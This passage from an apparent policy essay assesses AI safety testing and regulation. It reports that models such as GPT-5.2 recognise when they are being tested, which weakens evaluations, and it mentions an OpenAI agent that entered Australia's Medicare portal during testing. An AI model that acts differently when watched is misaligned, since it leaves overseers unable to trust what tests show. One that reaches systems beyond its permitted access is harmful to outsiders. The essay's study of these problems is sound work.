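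More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so a sign that appeared in 1% of real conversations would appear in at most 2.6% of simulated ones. The rates in conventional safety tests were generally much further off.

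This method probably works best for everyday faults. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many severe risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. Such a task therefore gives a model good evidence that it is being tested, however realistic the surroundings. Regulators should trust a test that finds no sign of a rare catastrophic risk less than one that finds no sign of, for example, bad medical advice.

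### Harm during testing, and harm prevented

Testing can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was also internal. A rule that requires tests before release but doesn't require them to be contained could expose outsiders to the model it is meant to protect them from.

These incidents are a reason to test more carefully, but testing is still worth doing because tests and early access have led developers to change what they release. For example, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking capabilities.

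But these are individual cases, and companies choose which successes to publicise. Nobody publishes how many models were tested, how many had serious faults, and how many the developer then changed or held back. Chinese officials probably come closest to having that information, but they publish only the successful filings.

### Has any regime reduced harm?

No good study shows that any of these regimes has reduced harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether New York City's law has made hiring discrimination better or worse. Wang and colleagues found little evidence comparing voluntary with mandatory approaches. The costs of the EU's high-risk duties are only estimates, and the benefits can't be measured until companies have to comply with them.

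Researchers could study the effect of the EU's duties on hiring tools by sending employers matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, before and after the duties start in December 2027. They could compare newly covered tools with older ones that keep their exemption. The comparison would be imperfect, because developers of biased tools have the most reason to sell early and keep the exemption. However, it would measure what happens to applicants rather than what companies write.

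Incident reports are harder to use. Suppose companies report ten of the 100 incidents that happen each year. A new law then cuts incidents to 60 and gets companies to report half of them. Reports triple to 30, although incidents have fallen by 40%. Officials would need an independent estimate of unreported incidents before they could draw any conclusion from the trend.

There may never be enough data to tell whether the duties prevent catastrophes, because a decade without one is likely either way. Regulators can still count the dangerous faults that tests find and check whether developers fix them before release. The EU's AI Office and CAISI could publish those totals without revealing test questions or trade secrets.
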